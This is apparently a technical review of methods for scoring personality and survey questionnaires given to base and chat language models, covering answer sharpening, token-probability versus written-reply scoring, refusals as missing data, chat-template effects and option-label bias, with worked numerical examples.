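*The One-Word Census* (2026), which asks for one-word answers in 96 categories, finds more continuity. Given about six candidate answers per category, the base models it examined ranked the one most popular among language models first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. Post-training then concentrated probability on such answers. In OLMo 3.1 32B, entropy fell from 5.88 bits in the base model to 2.44 after supervised fine-tuning, the stage that trains a model on example conversations, which is roughly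 like going from an even choice among 59 answers to an even choice among five. The researchers sampled the base model's text as plain continuations, so some of the drop reflects the model learning to answer the question at all.

The concentration also seems to happen early in post-training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measures confidence from 0 to 1, where lower entropy over the answer options means higher confidence. Confidence was already near its maximum before direct preference optimization, a later stage that trains on pairs of better and worse replies. Models with similar agreement scores could still differ widely in confidence, so the score alone doesn't show how concentrated the answer probabilities are.

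Chat models give similar results on survey questions, though this evidence doesn't include a base model for comparison. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, a model answered 20 opinion questions as five different people, 50 times each. It gave the same answer every time in 57 of the 100 combinations of question and person.

None of these experiments measures the Big Five, and the size of the effect varies a lot between models. But the results make sharpening likely enough that researchers should check the full distributions before interpreting a difference in expected scores.

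### When the options are words

Digits are convenient answer options because each is usually a single token. If the options are phrases, the model's probability for an option is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and longer phrases have more probabilities to multiply.

Suppose a model gives the two tokens of "very accurate" probabilities of 0.20 and 0.50, so the phrase has a probability of 0.10. Suppose also that the four words of "neither accurate nor inaccurate" are one token each and get 0.08, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95, for a phrase probability of 0.065. "Very accurate" is more probable, so the item scores 5. But if the researcher corrects for length by averaging the log-probabilities per token, the item scores 3, because the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.32 for "very accurate" and 0.50 for the longer phrase. The longer phrase has the higher average because its last three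 words are easy to predict after "neither".

An answer's wording affects its score, apart from its length. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out that different ways of saying the same thing compete for probability. Their example asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option listed, but the model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't listed. On a personality item, "agree" competes in the same way with "yes", "true" and "that sounds like me". A base model probably loses more probability to such alternatives than a chat model does, since it hasn't had the same training in repeating the options it was given.

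Holtzman and colleagues' remedy divides each option's probability by its probability in a neutral context:

score of option y = P(y | full prompt) / P(y | neutral ending of the prompt).

An option then scores highly if the question makes it more likely than usual, even if its wording is rare. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the largest GPT-3 model got 33.2% right by raw probability, 43.8% by average log-probability and 58.0% with the new rule. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the best continuation of a text, the same model got 57.6%, 77.2% and 53.5% with the same three rules, so no rule was best on both tests.

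Researchers can use the correct answers in those tests to see which rule works better, but personality items have no correct answers. Dividing by a neutral baseline may also remove a tendency that matters, because a chat model that tends to say "agree" to any statement will have a high baseline for "agree". Whether to remove that tendency depends on what the researcher wants the score to measure.

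Caron and Srivastava (2022), in *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, were among the first to score a personality test with sentence probabilities. They made five versions of "I am the life of the party" by adding "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" or "always" after "I am", and took the answer from the version to which GPT-2 gave the highest probability. Using single adverbs kept the options about the same length. GPT-2 scored at the 25th percentile of the human population for agreeableness and the 73rd for conscientiousness.

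The paper warns that some adverbs may be more common than others in the training data, which could shift these absolute scores. It says this should matter less when comparing one model's scores before and after a change in context. That reasoning doesn't extend to comparing base and chat models, because post-training can change how often a model uses "always" or "never" in general.

A model's preference for certain digits or letters can also affect scores. When Ansari asked for a random number from 1 to 5, the top answer was 3 in 30 of 33 tests of chat models. Chat models typically gave 1 and 5 less than 0.1% of the average probability of 2, 3 and 4, compared with about 60% for base models. If some of this carries over to questionnaires, a chat model will avoid the ends of a numbered scale regardless of the item's content. Letters avoid this problem, but "A" is also an English word, and a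 model may favor a particular letter or position in the list. The model must also connect each letter to the text beside it, which base and chat models may not do equally well.

### A control with known answers

It's hard to tell from a personality test whether a chat model differs from its base model in a trait or is just better at using the rating scale. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) provides a useful control because it tests something with a known answer. The study gave pairs of sentences, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", to base and chat versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each with about 7 billion parameters. A model passes an item if it scores the more plausible sentence higher.

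The researchers measured this in two main ways. They compared the log-probabilities of the two sentences, with no question or rating scale. They also asked the models about plausibility in several formats, including a rating from 1 to 7 with the output limited to those digits. Mistral's results on the hardest set of sentences were:

| Method | Base | Chat | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence log-probabilities | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
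| Likert rating from 1 to 7 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Choosing sentence 1 or 2 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The log-probabilities show that Mistral's base model already distinguished plausible events from implausible ones, and did so better than the chat model. Its poor result on the Likert test therefore came from difficulty expressing what it had learned as a rating. The Likert ratings alone would wrongly suggest that post-training taught Mistral which events are plausible. Even the chat model did much worse with ratings, scoring 0.61 when rating sentences and 0.84 when choosing between them.

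Ratings are also at a disadvantage here because two sentences can get the same number, and a tie doesn't count as a pass. A score of 0.46 therefore doesn't show that the base model preferred the implausible sentences.

Across all three model families and three sets of sentences, log-probabilities gave accuracies between 0.71 and 0.97. The chat models usually did about as well as their base models or slightly worse. Prompting worked for Mistral in some formats, but Falcon and MPT performed at chance with every prompt. These are small models from 2023, and newer chat models are likely to handle a seven-point scale better. Unless base models have improved as much, that would widen the gap between chat and base models in how well they use the answer format.

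On a personality test, a base model that handles the format poorly would score near the middle on every trait, which would create the false shift described in the previous section.

Wu and Shi's results show that a model can pass a simple check and still have this problem. Their base version of Gemma 4 gave the true statement "Dr Bauer is a physician" an expected score of 5.48 out of 6 and "Dr Bauer is a fish" 2.30. The chat model gave them 4.90 and 1.00. Both models could evidently use the scale, but on short texts that stated a person's motive outright, the base model's ratings for opposite motives were only 0.45 to 0.50 points apart, compared with 2.32 to 2.71 for the chat model. A half-point difference was almost the whole range of the base model's motive ratings but a small part of the chat model's. Wu and Shi had planned to compare the two models' motive ratings but concluded that the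 comparison was uninformative.

### How far the choice of method moves survey answers

Ahnert and colleagues ran the largest test of scoring methods, using the eight variants described in the first section. They generated 32 million answers to four political surveys. They gave ten models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families descriptions of real survey respondents and asked the models to predict each person's answer. They also varied whether the options appeared as full text or with labels such as A, B and C, and whether they were in the original or reversed order.

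They measured accuracy with the macro-averaged F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every answer option equal weight. The table shows how much F1 changed when they replaced first-token probabilities with another method, after accounting for the model and how the options appeared. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Method | US vote, 2016 | German vote, 2017 | German vote, 2025 | US social attitudes, 2021 |
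|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token restricted | +0.082* | +0.051* | +0.066 | −0.032* |
| Answer prefix | +0.013 | +0.069* | +0.059 | −0.021* |
| Restricted choice | +0.148* | +0.242* | +0.218* | +0.015 |
| Restricted reasoning | +0.138* | +0.219* | +0.196* | +0.052* |
| Open-ended classification | +0.127* | +0.215* | +0.184* | +0.037* |

The gains are large for the German elections, where respondents had nine or ten options. This is partly because token-probability methods produced more invalid replies, which the researchers counted as wrong.

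The 2021 survey is the closest to a personality questionnaire because its questions use a five-point scale. The choice of method affected F1 much less on this survey. The methods may still have given different ratings, since accuracy was low and two methods can match human answers equally badly while disagreeing with each other.

A separate analysis used Fleiss's kappa to measure whether answers stayed the same when the labels or order of the options changed. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average kappa over the surveys was 0.23 with first-token probabilities and 0.49 when the models had to write one permitted option. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, the averages were 0.27 and 0.74. Blocking all other tokens raised the first-token average for the larger models to 0.53. A chat model's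 answer can therefore depend on the labels and order of the options, much more with some scoring methods than with others.

Ahnert and colleagues recommend against token-probability methods because these methods matched human respondents poorly. A model's rating of its own personality has no human answer to match, so their ranking of methods doesn't apply to it. They also tested no base models and leave open whether their results apply outside survey simulation. Their results still show that changing the scoring method can change a model's answers with no change in training, which is enough to confound any comparison that scores base and chat models differently.

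Using token probabilities for both models removes that confound, but it may still put one of them at a disadvantage. Ahnert and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models do better when they write an answer because this resembles their training tasks, and a chat model's first token may not match its written reply. By contrast, Kauf and colleagues' base version of Mistral did well on sentence probabilities but poorly when it had to produce a rating.

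## Experiments on written answers, refusals and hedges

A chat model may open its reply with "Sure!", a disclaimer or a refusal, and give the rating later or not at all. Suppose a model opens with "Sure" 96% of the time and with a digit 4% of the time, most often a 3. First-token scoring rescales the digit probabilities and records a 3, even if nearly all the "Sure" replies go on to give a 4.

A refusal can disappear in the same way. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) asked models yes-or-no questions, discarded every first token that meant neither, including the "As" of "As an AI model I cannot", and calculated the answer from the remaining tokens. A model that was about to refuse was therefore still recorded as answering yes or no. If the model had written out its reply, the same question would have counted as missing.

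Chat models can be very predictable in how they begin a reply. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that on math problems, the chat version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995, while the base version spread probability more evenly across tokens. If a token with that probability isn't a rating, the five ratings together have a probability of at most 0.005. Base and chat models also seem to differ most at the start of a reply. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) compares their preferred tokens at each position and finds that disagreement falls after the opening and stays low. First-token scoring therefore compares the two models where a change in writing style is most likely to affect the result.

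### First tokens and written replies

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often a chat model's first-token probabilities and its written reply give different answers. They gave six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 opinion-survey questions, as well as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. For each question they recorded the option with the highest first-token probability, then let the model write its reply and used a trained classifier to identify the option in the reply. They repeated each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time.

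The prompts also varied in how strictly they constrained the reply. The loosest asked the model to select one option. One stricter version required only a single letter, another required the reply to start with a letter, and a fourth included an example that ended "Answer: C".

On the opinion questions, the mismatch in the Llama 2 family ranged from 66.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 13.3% for the 70-billion one. Refusals explained part of the mismatch, but many cases occurred when the model did choose an option in its reply. Stricter wording reduced the mismatch for five of the six models, while the example increased it for most of them. With the example, the largest Llama 2 model's first-token answer was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the instruction was to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. This matters for comparisons with base models,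 which are often given worked examples to show them the format.

*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, added Google's Gemma 7B. The table shows both papers' results on MMLU, where the models had to answer with a single letter.

| Chat model | Mismatch | Accuracy from written replies | Accuracy from first tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3 | 65.9 |
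| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 50.8 | 30.2 |

The follow-up reports a slightly higher accuracy for Llama 2 7B's written replies, 43.1. With either figure, the two methods disagree on about half of this model's answers but differ by only six to eight points in overall accuracy. Two scoring methods in a personality study could likewise give similar trait averages but different ratings for many items.

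*Look at the Text* explains that the first-token method comes from testing base models. Researchers kept using it for chat models, even though chat models can write an answer.

Llama 2's replies always began with a space and Gemma's usually with "Answer:", so the researchers also tried reading the answer from the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. This made the answers slightly more stable under changes to the wording or the order of the options, but written replies were still more stable. When only the option order changed, the entropy of Gemma's answers was 0.87 by first token and 0.56 by written reply. For Mistral, whose replies usually started with an option letter, it was 0.52 by both methods.

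### Later models and written reasoning

These experiments used models from 2023 and early 2024, so their mismatch rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent check on 13 base and post-trained versions of OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They started each reply with "Answer:", read the probabilities of the option letters, and then let the model continue writing. For nearly every model, the written letter matched the most probable one on roughly 98% or more of the trials. Models named one letter and then argued for another in at most 0.2% of replies to a single question.

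That is a much better result than in 2024, but much of the improvement comes from the prefilled "Answer:", which leaves no place for a preamble. The questions were also factual, so the models had less reason to refuse than on a personality test. When Ahnert and colleagues took answers from token probabilities, invalid answers were especially common with reasoning models. Newer models still have the problem, although a well-chosen prefix can avoid much of it.

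Because a reasoning model's first token opens its reasoning, Ahnert and colleagues read the probabilities at the first token after the reasoning ends. This gives the probability of each rating following one particular piece of reasoning, and the same model might reason differently on another attempt. The overall probability of rating k is an average over all the reasoning texts r that the model could write:

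P(k) = Σ P(r) × P(k | r).

Suppose half of a chat model's reasoning texts lead to a rating of 2 and half to a 4, and the model assigns 99% probability to one rating once it has finished reasoning. A researcher who reads the probabilities after only one text will see near certainty in a 2 or a 4, even though the ratings over many texts are evenly split and average 3. The model will look far more certain than it is, which is easy to mistake for the sharpening described in the previous section.

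It isn't clear how much reasoning changes self-ratings. Ahnert and colleagues ran two Qwen 3 models with and without reasoning, and found that it did not consistently bring the models' answers closer to those of human respondents and in some cases made the match worse. Self-ratings could behave differently. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) includes both Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-4B-Instruct to test models with and without reasoning. A base model has no reasoning step by default, so letting the chat model reason adds another difference between the two pipelines.

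### Turning a reply into a rating

Scoring written replies avoids the first-token problem but depends on answer extraction, which can be inaccurate. In *My Answer is C*, a simple program that searched for an option letter correctly classified only 55% of the replies to opinion questions, while a trained classifier reached 99%. The simple program got 72% right for Llama 2 13B but only 25% for Llama 2 7B. Since its accuracy varied this much between two sizes of the same chat model, it may also differ between a chat model and its base model.

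Hedged replies are difficult for any scoring rule. One reply in the same study contained the answer "Somewhat favorable" followed by a disclaimer that the model had no personal opinions. A program that treats every disclaimer as a refusal would discard this usable answer. Another reply gave two neighboring options, "a little more positively" and "a lot more positively". On a personality scale, the equivalent reply "3 or 4" could be scored as 3, 4, 3.5 or missing, and the researcher has to decide which before looking at the results.

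Asking for reasoning can also cause extraction errors. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) asked models without built-in reasoning to explain themselves before answering, partly to reduce missing responses. The models repeated the scale in their replies, so the researchers had to remove phrases such as "1 to 7" before extracting the answers, because a program could mistake those numbers for the answer.

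Base models fail in other ways. After "My rating is", a base model might continue with "8 out of 10", because many ratings in its training data use that scale. It might also repeat the list of options instead of choosing one, or give a rating and then write and answer the next questionnaire item. Even when the prompt included "Answer:" and listed four options, the base version of Mistral wrote no letter in up to a tenth of Yao and colleagues' trials. The base version of Qwen2.5 had the same problem on one set of questions. The post-trained versions of both models wrote a letter almost every time.

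These failures make it hard to find one simple rule that suits both kinds of model. Take two invented replies, both of which mean 4:

| Reply | First number | Last number |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model: "On a scale of 1 to 5, I would say 4." | 1 | 4 |
| Base model: "4. I see myself as someone who tends to be lazy. My rating is 2." | 4 | 2 |

The correct answer is the first number in the base model's text but the last number in the chat model's reply. Using either rule for both models would create a difference of two or three points on this item, even though it would look fair. Cutting off the base model's text after its first answer would fix this example, and checking against a sample of replies coded by hand would test whether the fix works in general.

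A researcher could discard an off-scale answer such as "8 out of 10", convert it to about 4 on the five-point scale, or ask again. If base models tend to write high numbers like this in place of "strongly agree", discarding those answers lowers the base model's average on forward-keyed items and makes the chat model look higher by comparison.

### What changes when a model has to choose

Researchers often deal with refusals by telling the model it must pick an option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects answers to the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 statements with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave this test to language models, ten used prompts meant to force a choice.

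Without such a prompt, none of the ten chat models in the new study answered consistently. GPT-4 gave no valid answers, Llama 2 7B gave them for 6.5% of the statements, and Mistral 7B v0.1, the most compliant model, gave them for 75.8%. The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95 of them the model stressed that it couldn't hold an opinion, but only 6 were outright refusals. Most argued for both sides, and 22 argued for one. A program that labels all of these replies as refusals therefore discards some that clearly favor one side.

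The researchers added four forcing prompts, ranging from "Only answer with the label" to one saying that the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die. Mistral 7B v0.1 gave a valid answer every time with all four prompts, while the GPT-4 models gave few or no valid answers. Llama 2 complied with the plain instructions but not with the prompts that included threats. The same forcing prompt can therefore produce complete data from one model and almost none from another.

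Forced answers also differed from what the models wrote at length. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B v0.1 wrote texts such as blog posts on each statement, with an instruction to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in its texts. Mistral did the same on 23. No statement moved from disagreement to agreement. A tendency to agree in multiple-choice tests or to disagree in opinion pieces could explain this. On a personality test, a tendency to agree would raise scores most on scales with few reverse-keyed items.

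Longer answers also change with the prompt. When answering at length, Mistral agreed with a statement under one prompt and disagreed under another for 10 of the 62 statements, and GPT-3.5 did so for 13. Multiple-choice answers were somewhat less stable, with 14 such contradictions for Mistral and 23 for GPT-3.5. Asking Mistral how it "perceives" the statements instead of asking for its "perspective" moved its economic score from −3.6 to −6.0.

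Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes no side by default, researchers shouldn't draw conclusions about it from the side it takes when forced. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses the same test, accepts that fixed options miss much of what a model might say but defends them as a consistent and practical way to compare many models. Both points seem right, but consistency is of limited help when comparing a base model with a chat model. An order to choose may barely change the base model's answer, because that model has no trained habit of declining, but it overrides what the chat model would normally do.

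Most personality questionnaires have a midpoint, such as 3 on a five-point scale, so a chat model can answer without taking a side. A 3 may mean that the model is average on the trait or that the item doesn't apply to an AI, but both answers get the same score.

### Refused items as missing data

If researchers don't force an answer, they have to decide how to handle the items a model leaves out. Dropping them leaves the model's average score unchanged only if the missing ratings would have had the same average as the rest. Suppose a chat model takes a neuroticism test with ten items rated from 1 to 5, where higher ratings mean more neuroticism. It rates six items at 2 and refuses four, such as "worries a lot", that it would have rated 4. With all ten ratings, it would score (6 × 2 + 4 × 4) / 10 = 2.8, the same as a base model that answers every item and scores 2.8. If researchers drop the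 refused items, the chat model scores 2 and wrongly appears less neurotic than the base model.

| What the researcher does with the four refusals | Chat model's score | Apparent post-training effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the ratings the model would have given | 2.8 | 0 |
| Replaces them with the midpoint, 3 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| Drops them | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Reads "I have no feelings" as strong disagreement, 1 | 1.6 | −1.2 |

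All three practical options make the chat model look less neurotic than its base model, by 0.4 to 1.2 points. When the researcher drops the refused items, the error is

share of items refused × (mean of the answered items − mean of the refused items),

which here is 0.4 × (2 − 4) = −0.8.

Scoring a disclaimer as strong disagreement causes another problem when a test includes reverse-keyed items. If two of the four refused items were reverse-keyed, such as "is relaxed, handles stress well", the answer "I have no feelings" would score 1 (very low neuroticism) on two items and, after reversal, 5 (very high neuroticism) on the other two. The overall score would be 2.4 instead of 1.6.

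A researcher can calculate the lowest and highest possible scores even when ratings are missing. Setting the four refusals to 1 gives a score of 1.6, and setting them to 5 gives 3.2. The base model's 2.8 falls inside that range, so the researcher can't tell whether the chat model scores lower, higher or the same. On a five-point scale, the gap between the lowest and highest possible scores is four times the share of refused items, so refusing 10% of the items creates a gap of 0.4 points.

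There is good evidence that refusals depend on the item. In *My Answer is C*, Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, although these questions have correct answers. On the opinion survey, it refused 51.4% of the time. The refusal rate fell at higher sampling temperatures, so a setting seemingly unrelated to personality can change which items are missing.

Newer models leave some kinds of personality items unanswered more often than others. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine deployed chat models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven questionnaires in Chinese and English. Over five runs in each language, 13.32% of the items had no valid answer. The rate was 27.44% for emotional stability, the reverse of neuroticism, but below 3.4% for dominance, moral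 disengagement and sadistic impulse. Models seem to decline mainly when an item asks about their own feelings or social life, so items that describe a situation and ask what to do may get fewer refusals.

If a single emotional stability score were missing 27.44% of its items, its possible range would be 1.1 points wide. Shao and colleagues calculated each score from the answered items only. They found high emotional stability in most of the models, but this could partly depend on which items the models answered.

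The rates also depend on how many attempts a model gets. Shao and colleagues made up to five attempts at each item and kept the first valid rating. If a model refuses an item half the time, and each attempt is independent, all five attempts fail only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). The final set of ratings would be almost complete even though the model refuses half the requests. They also limited replies to 32 tokens, so a long disclaimer could have reached the limit before the model gave a rating.

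### Whether a refused item has a rating

The worked example assumes that the chat model would have rated the four refused items at 4. One objection is that a chat model has no hidden rating for an item it refuses, whereas a person who skips a question about anxiety can reasonably be assumed to be withholding a true answer. On this view, if the model responds to "worries a lot" by saying it has no feelings, that is its answer, and 2.8 is not its real score.

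Röttger and colleagues' results lend this objection some support, because a model's forced answer depends on how the researcher forces it. A forced rating is best understood as the model's response to that particular prompt. The objection is weaker for items that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes rates. The ratings it does give are real responses to the same question, although they may not represent what it would have answered on the attempts it refused.

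If the missing ratings exist, the full score lies between 1.6 and 3.2. If they don't, that range still shows how much the score could change depending on how the researcher treats refusals. But the objection does rule out filling in a single number and treating the result as a complete test.

Shao and colleagues propose treating non-answers as a result to keep alongside the ratings. Their data suggest that non-answers are far from random. DeepSeek-V3.2 left 37.81% of items unanswered, compared with 1.94% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and every model left more items unanswered in English than in Chinese. A classifier given only which items were missing could identify the model in about 67% to 78% of runs, compared with 11% by guessing. Dropping the missing items would therefore discard a stable difference between the models. This difference can still depend on the prompt, however. When the researchers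 used a second version of the instructions, the non-answer rate changed most on the Big Five questionnaire.

For a comparison of base and chat models, this would mean reporting both the change in the share of items answered and the difference in ratings on the items both models answered. In the worked example, post-training lowered the share answered from 100% to 60%, which is a real change in behavior but not a change in neuroticism. If the base model also rated the six shared items at 2 and the other four at 4, the difference in ratings would be zero, as it should be. This comparison leaves out the four refused items, where post-training may matter most.

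The total number of non-answers isn't enough to compare base and chat models. Shao and colleagues tested no base models, and their non-answer category combines refusals, statements that an item doesn't apply, empty replies and text that no rule could convert. A chat model that declines 10% of the items would have the same non-answer rate as a base model that answers 10% of them with unconvertible text such as "8 out of 10".

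## Experiments that change the prompt

A base model that completes "I see myself as someone who worries a lot. My rating is" has to infer who is filling in the form, while a chat template identifies the next speaker as the assistant. The base and chat models' scores may therefore differ because they describe different speakers.

### Three prompts for the same item

Here are three ways to present "worries a lot" without changing the item or the scale.

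| Prompt | Text around the item | Likely speaker | What the rating describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous form | The statement, the scale and "My rating is" | Someone who fills in personality questionnaires | What the model expects of such people |
| Interview transcript | A journalist puts the statement to a nurse after a night shift, and the text stops where her answer begins | The nurse | What the model expects of a nurse in that situation |
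| Assistant dialogue | A user puts the statement to an AI assistant, and the text stops where the reply begins | The assistant | For a base model, what it expects of an AI assistant; for a chat model, how it learned to answer as one |

A base model's probability for rating k is an average over the speakers s who could have written the text:

P(k | prompt) = Σ P(s | prompt) × P(k | s, prompt).

Suppose a base model predicts an average rating of 3.2 from an ordinary adult, 4.5 from a patient with anxiety and 1.5 from an AI assistant. If the model gives these speakers probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% when it sees the anonymous form, the expected score is 3.31. If it gives the assistant 90% and the ordinary adult 10% when it sees the dialogue, the expected score is 1.67. Changing the prompt lowers the score by more than 1.6 points without any training.

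If the chat model scores 1.5 in its template, the apparent effect of post-training is −1.81 when the base model filled in the form, but only −0.17 when it continued the dialogue. Both figures are correct, but the larger one includes the change from an unknown person to an assistant, which some researchers would count as part of that effect. The smaller one measures how far the trained assistant differs from the assistant the base model portrays. That portrayal comes from the base model's training data, which for recent models probably includes many conversations with earlier chatbots.

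The base prompt in *The Personality Illusion* is close to the anonymous form, except when the system prompt mentions an assistant.

### Turning the chat template off

Researchers can test part of this by giving a chat model the same plain text as its base model. Maczan (2026) did so in *As a Language Model* with eight pairs of 1- to 9-billion-parameter models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. The chat models also answered the same prompts inside their chat templates.

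Ten of the prompts invited the model to talk about itself, for example by describing what was happening computationally as it wrote. Each model answered each prompt ten times per condition. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, marked whether each reply described the model's inner experience or abilities as absent or limited ("I'm just a language model") and whether it claimed to feel or wonder something. The judge also scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how strongly it referred to the model itself.

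| | Base model, plain text | Chat model, plain text | Chat model, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Replies that claim experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |
| Self-reference score | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 |

When both models get plain text, the chat models make claims of experience almost three times as often as the base models. Adding the template nearly eliminates these claims. The usual comparison, between the first and last columns, combines these opposite effects into a small decrease, so a researcher who relied on it alone would conclude that post-training made the claims rarer.

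For disclaimers, the change of model and the template have effects in the same direction. Of the 41-point difference between the first and last columns, 24 points come from the change of model and 17 from the template.

The template also makes chat models talk about themselves without being asked. On prompts that let the model write about anything, the self-reference score was 0.04 for base models, 0.09 for chat models with plain text and 0.63 for chat models with the template. Almost all of the increase comes from the template, which fits the idea that it indicates who is speaking.

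Maczan did not put base models in the chat template, so 24 and 17 points are only one way to divide the 41-point difference. Unless the template affects both models equally, the division depends on whether the template or the model is changed first. If base models still disclaimed 12% of the time in the template, adding the template first would account for none of the difference, and then changing the model would account for all 41 points. If they disclaimed 40% of the time, the template would account for 28 points and the change of model for 13.

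An experiment on three of the chat models gives some idea of how the template works. Maczan computed each model's average internal activity when it disclaimed, subtracted the average when it didn't, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activity while it answered plain-text prompts. This raised the disclaimer rate from 28% to 50% in Qwen 2.5 7B, from 33% to 53% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 75% in Gemma 2 9B, at least matching each model's rate with the template. As a control, Maczan used a random change of the same size, which had little effect on Llama and Gemma but lowered Qwen's disclaimer rate by 25 percentage points, for reasons that remain unclear.

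The template increased disclaimers and reduced claims of experience in all eight models. The judge's labels for disclaimers matched Maczan's on all 87 replies that Maczan labeled by hand. The prompts were for free text rather than ratings, so the results don't show how the template changes a Big Five score. They do suggest that it can change which items a chat model answers, because disclaimers often replace ratings.

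### Testing both models in both formats

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, include the condition that Maczan left out. They tested 120 pairs of models with both plain text and the chat model's template, though they studied how well models predict people's decisions in games such as bargaining rather than personality. Every prompt ended partway through a structured answer so that the next token would be the decision, and the researchers read that token's probability the same way for all models. In each pair, the model whose predictions correlated better with the human decisions won.

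Base models won 213 of 235 comparisons (91%, or 9.7 to 1) when each model had its usual format. They won about 83% (5.0 to 1) when both models had plain text and about 84% (5.3 to 1) when both had the chat template. The format therefore explains little of base models' advantage in this task.

The three ratios may not come from exactly the same pairs, because the researchers dropped a pair whenever either model gave the decision words less than 80% of its probability. Counting wins also leaves out the size of each difference. But the base models' advantage appears in both shared formats, so the format alone can't have caused it. None of the personality comparisons described so far includes such a test.

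Shapira and colleagues also tried 14 other wordings. Base models became unusable when natural language or a simplified version replaced the structured format, because they gave very little probability to the decision words. A personality prompt that sounds natural in conversation could similarly lead a base model to give little probability to the answer options.

### Option labels and their order

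Even when the speaker is clear, a model may choose an answer because of its label. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey that covers topics such as age, work and health insurance. Each prompt had a question, lettered options and the word "Answer:". The researchers scored the options by the log-probabilities of their letters.

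They then changed the order of the answers while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. For a question with k options, they defined

A-bias = average probability of choosing "A" − 1/k.

A model that responded only to the content of the answers would have an A-bias of zero. Every model had a substantial A-bias, which was especially strong in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. Instruction-tuned models were about as biased as base models.

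Averaging over orders reduces the effect on the answers. Suppose a base model and its chat model answer an item with two options, "agree" and "disagree", and have these invented probabilities of agreeing:

| | "Agree" is A | "Agree" is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.525 |
| Chat model | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Post-training seems to lower agreement by 15 percentage points if the researcher always lists "agree" first, and to raise it by 20 points if "disagree" always comes first. Averaged over both orders, agreement rises by only 2.5 points. Both models got identical prompts in each case, but the base model prefers option A more strongly than the chat model does.

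When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged answers over different orders of the options, base models of every size gave each option nearly the same probability, whatever the question. Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were not consistently closer to the census results. Even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census results than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

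However, a uniform average doesn't prove that a base model has no preference about the content. Suppose its log-odds of agreeing are c + b when "agree" is A and c − b when "agree" is B, where c is the preference for agreeing and b is the preference for A. With c = 1 and b = 0, the model agrees 73% of the time. With c = 1 and b = 4, it agrees 99.3% of the time when "agree" is A and 4.7% when "agree" is B. The average is 52%, so the strong preference for A almost hides the preference for agreeing.

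If label preference adds to the log-odds in this way, averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would recover c. The problem should be smaller for large base models, whose A-bias was weaker. Their averaged answers were also nearly uniform, so hidden preferences probably don't explain the whole result.

On a five-point personality scale, researchers often average over just two orders, the usual one and its reverse. The middle option is third in both, so averaging can't remove a preference for the third label or position. The largest Llama 2 chat model usually gave C as its first-token answer under one of Wang and colleagues' prompts, so it would still look neutral on most items. Rotating the options through five orders puts each answer in each position once, but most of these orders no longer run from low to high.

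Changing the labels doesn't fully solve the problem either. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replaced the label "B" with "I", small models preferred "I", perhaps because many English sentences begin with that word. With letters of more similar frequency, such as R, S and N, models favored particular labels somewhat less but became more likely to choose an option because of its position.

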